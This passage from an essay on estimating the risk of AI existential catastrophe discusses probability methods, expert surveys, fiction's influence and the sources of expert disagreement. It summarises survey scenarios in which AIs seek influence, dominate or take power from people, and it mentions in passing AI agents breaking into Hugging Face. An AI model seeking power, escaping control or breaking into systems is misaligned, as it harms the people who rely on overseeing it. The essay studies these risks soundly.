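The philosopher Leonard Dung objects in a reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For instance, many misaligned superintelligences might block one another without anyone overseeing them. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a form of oversight, but Dung replies that the possibility affects the estimate only if the forecaster has thought of it. Because overlooking a way to survive makes the risk look too high and overlooking a way to die makes it look too low,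 he proposes using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper limit and arguments like Carlsmith's a lower one.

This is a sensible check for forgotten possibilities, but the limits hold only if the individual probabilities are right. The similarity between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent doesn't show that the two methods agree, because Carlsmith's figure runs to 2070 and the optimist's covers thousands of years.

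The estimate also depends on how many questions the problem is divided into. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject might answer 50 per cent every time, and the number of questions alone would then determine the result. The four survival stories would give an estimate of 6.25 per cent, and Carlsmith's six premises would give 1.6 per cent. A fifth survival story would halve the first figure to about 3 per cent.

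Whether one starts by assuming survival or destruction can also shift the burden of proof. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), another commentary, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways humanity could survive. Dung thinks neither side may treat its own view as true by default.

### What experts say

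Survey respondents estimate the overall probability directly instead of multiplying separate probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out between 2012 and 2014. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and technical researchers at around 7 per cent. According to the article, people who think the subject is silly may not reply, which would raise the average.

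In a large 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked how likely the same outcome was to result from "human inability to control" advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

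In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood somewhere in North America. The earthquake description is more specific, so it cannot be more probable, but it gives people a cause they can picture. A film about a rogue machine may similarly make a takeover seem more likely.

Most surveys ask only about catastrophe in general. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked about separate scenarios in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They told the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of these was to be the cause:

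- one AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence eventually take it from people;
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence;
- humans fight a war that AI has made worse;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed strongly. Each scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, yet 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. The researchers also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. More than two-thirds had lowered their estimate for the single dominant AI scenario since entering the field.

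Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's list sorts catastrophes by cause, while the fivefold grouping mixes causes with outcomes. The survey has no separate item for enslavement or manipulation, and people could die out under several of its headings. Its first three items all involve misaligned AI gaining power or people losing it, and the median respondent gave them 50 per cent between them. The survey assumed a catastrophe, so this doesn't mean a takeover has an even chance of happening. A researcher who put the total risk at 2 per cent and gave half of it to takeover would put the chance of a takeover at 1 per cent.

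The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its organisers also acknowledged that the scenarios partly overlapped. Newer surveys can also be outdated by the time they appear. The one AI Impacts published in September 2026 uses responses from December 2024, a year and a half before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, and they show, for instance, that concern about extinction is not confined to a few philosophers. But asking more people removes only the errors that differ from person to person, not a mistake that most of the field shares. A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of 10 per cent forecasts of rain with what happened, but nobody has that kind of record for human extinction.

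### Do stories sway people?

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society, credits novelists and playwrights such as Butler and Čapek with recognising the danger before computer scientists did. An idea can start in fiction and still be right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Fiction is still a poor guide to probability, because writers choose events that make a good story. A story needs a plot and heroes, so films tend to show a long war that people can win, rather than a superintelligence that works properly for fifty years or one that kills everybody immediately. Such films may make catastrophe in general seem too likely and its quickest forms too unlikely. They can also lead people to dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

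In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their humanity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear people will stop needing one another. They also hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will rise up against them.

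The last fear covers most of the violent scenarios, while obsolescence is closer to a gradual loss of control. None of the fears is specifically about manipulation. The study shows which ideas are common in stories, mostly from the English-speaking West, but it didn't test how those stories affect their audience.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked a representative sample of the British public how they felt about each of the four hopes and four fears. Only the hopes that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, which may reflect what they had seen in films. But the survey didn't compare people who watch such films with people who don't, so we can't tell how much of the anxiety came from fiction.

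Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) names the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as a prominent example of those who question how much attention existential risk deserves. It adds that such criticism appears often in the media but that hardly any scholars have developed it rigorously.

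Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about AI that warned of catastrophe, described present-day harms or described benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present-day harms, which remained their greater concern.

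This is direct evidence that stories about AI risk can change how people feel, at least for the length of a survey. It counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But newspapers and parliaments have limited time, so they could still be distracted even if individual readers aren't. Reading a headline is also very different from growing up with the *Terminator* films, and people who become more worried don't necessarily think catastrophe is more probable.

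None of these studies tested whether fiction changes experts' estimates. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil found in their review that academic papers also describe human-like machines, but they didn't establish that these descriptions came from novels or films.

### Why experts disagree

The reasons people give are more informative than their estimates. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models extracted each conclusion and the premises behind it, including some that the speaker left unsaid. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and found nothing that the models had invented.

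Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. That is closer to the paperclip machine than to a computer that hates people. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued, as Zador and LeCun do, that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm us because it is designed rather than evolved.

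Koçak and colleagues then compared opposing arguments in pairs to find the basic disagreements from which the others followed. Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises but 26 per cent of the basic disagreements. Claims about cause and effect were also over-represented. Claims about present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the basic disagreements, and claims about values were also under-represented.

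The podcast's host chooses his guests, so the counts don't measure how common each view is among experts. Guests may also give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. For example, someone who first worried about AI after seeing a film might not mention the film. Koçak and colleagues don't judge which arguments are sound.

One of their comparisons is between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Researchers can gather evidence on the first question by watching how fast new systems improve. The second is harder to test, because recovering from small failures doesn't show that people could recover from one caused by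 a system far more capable than they are.
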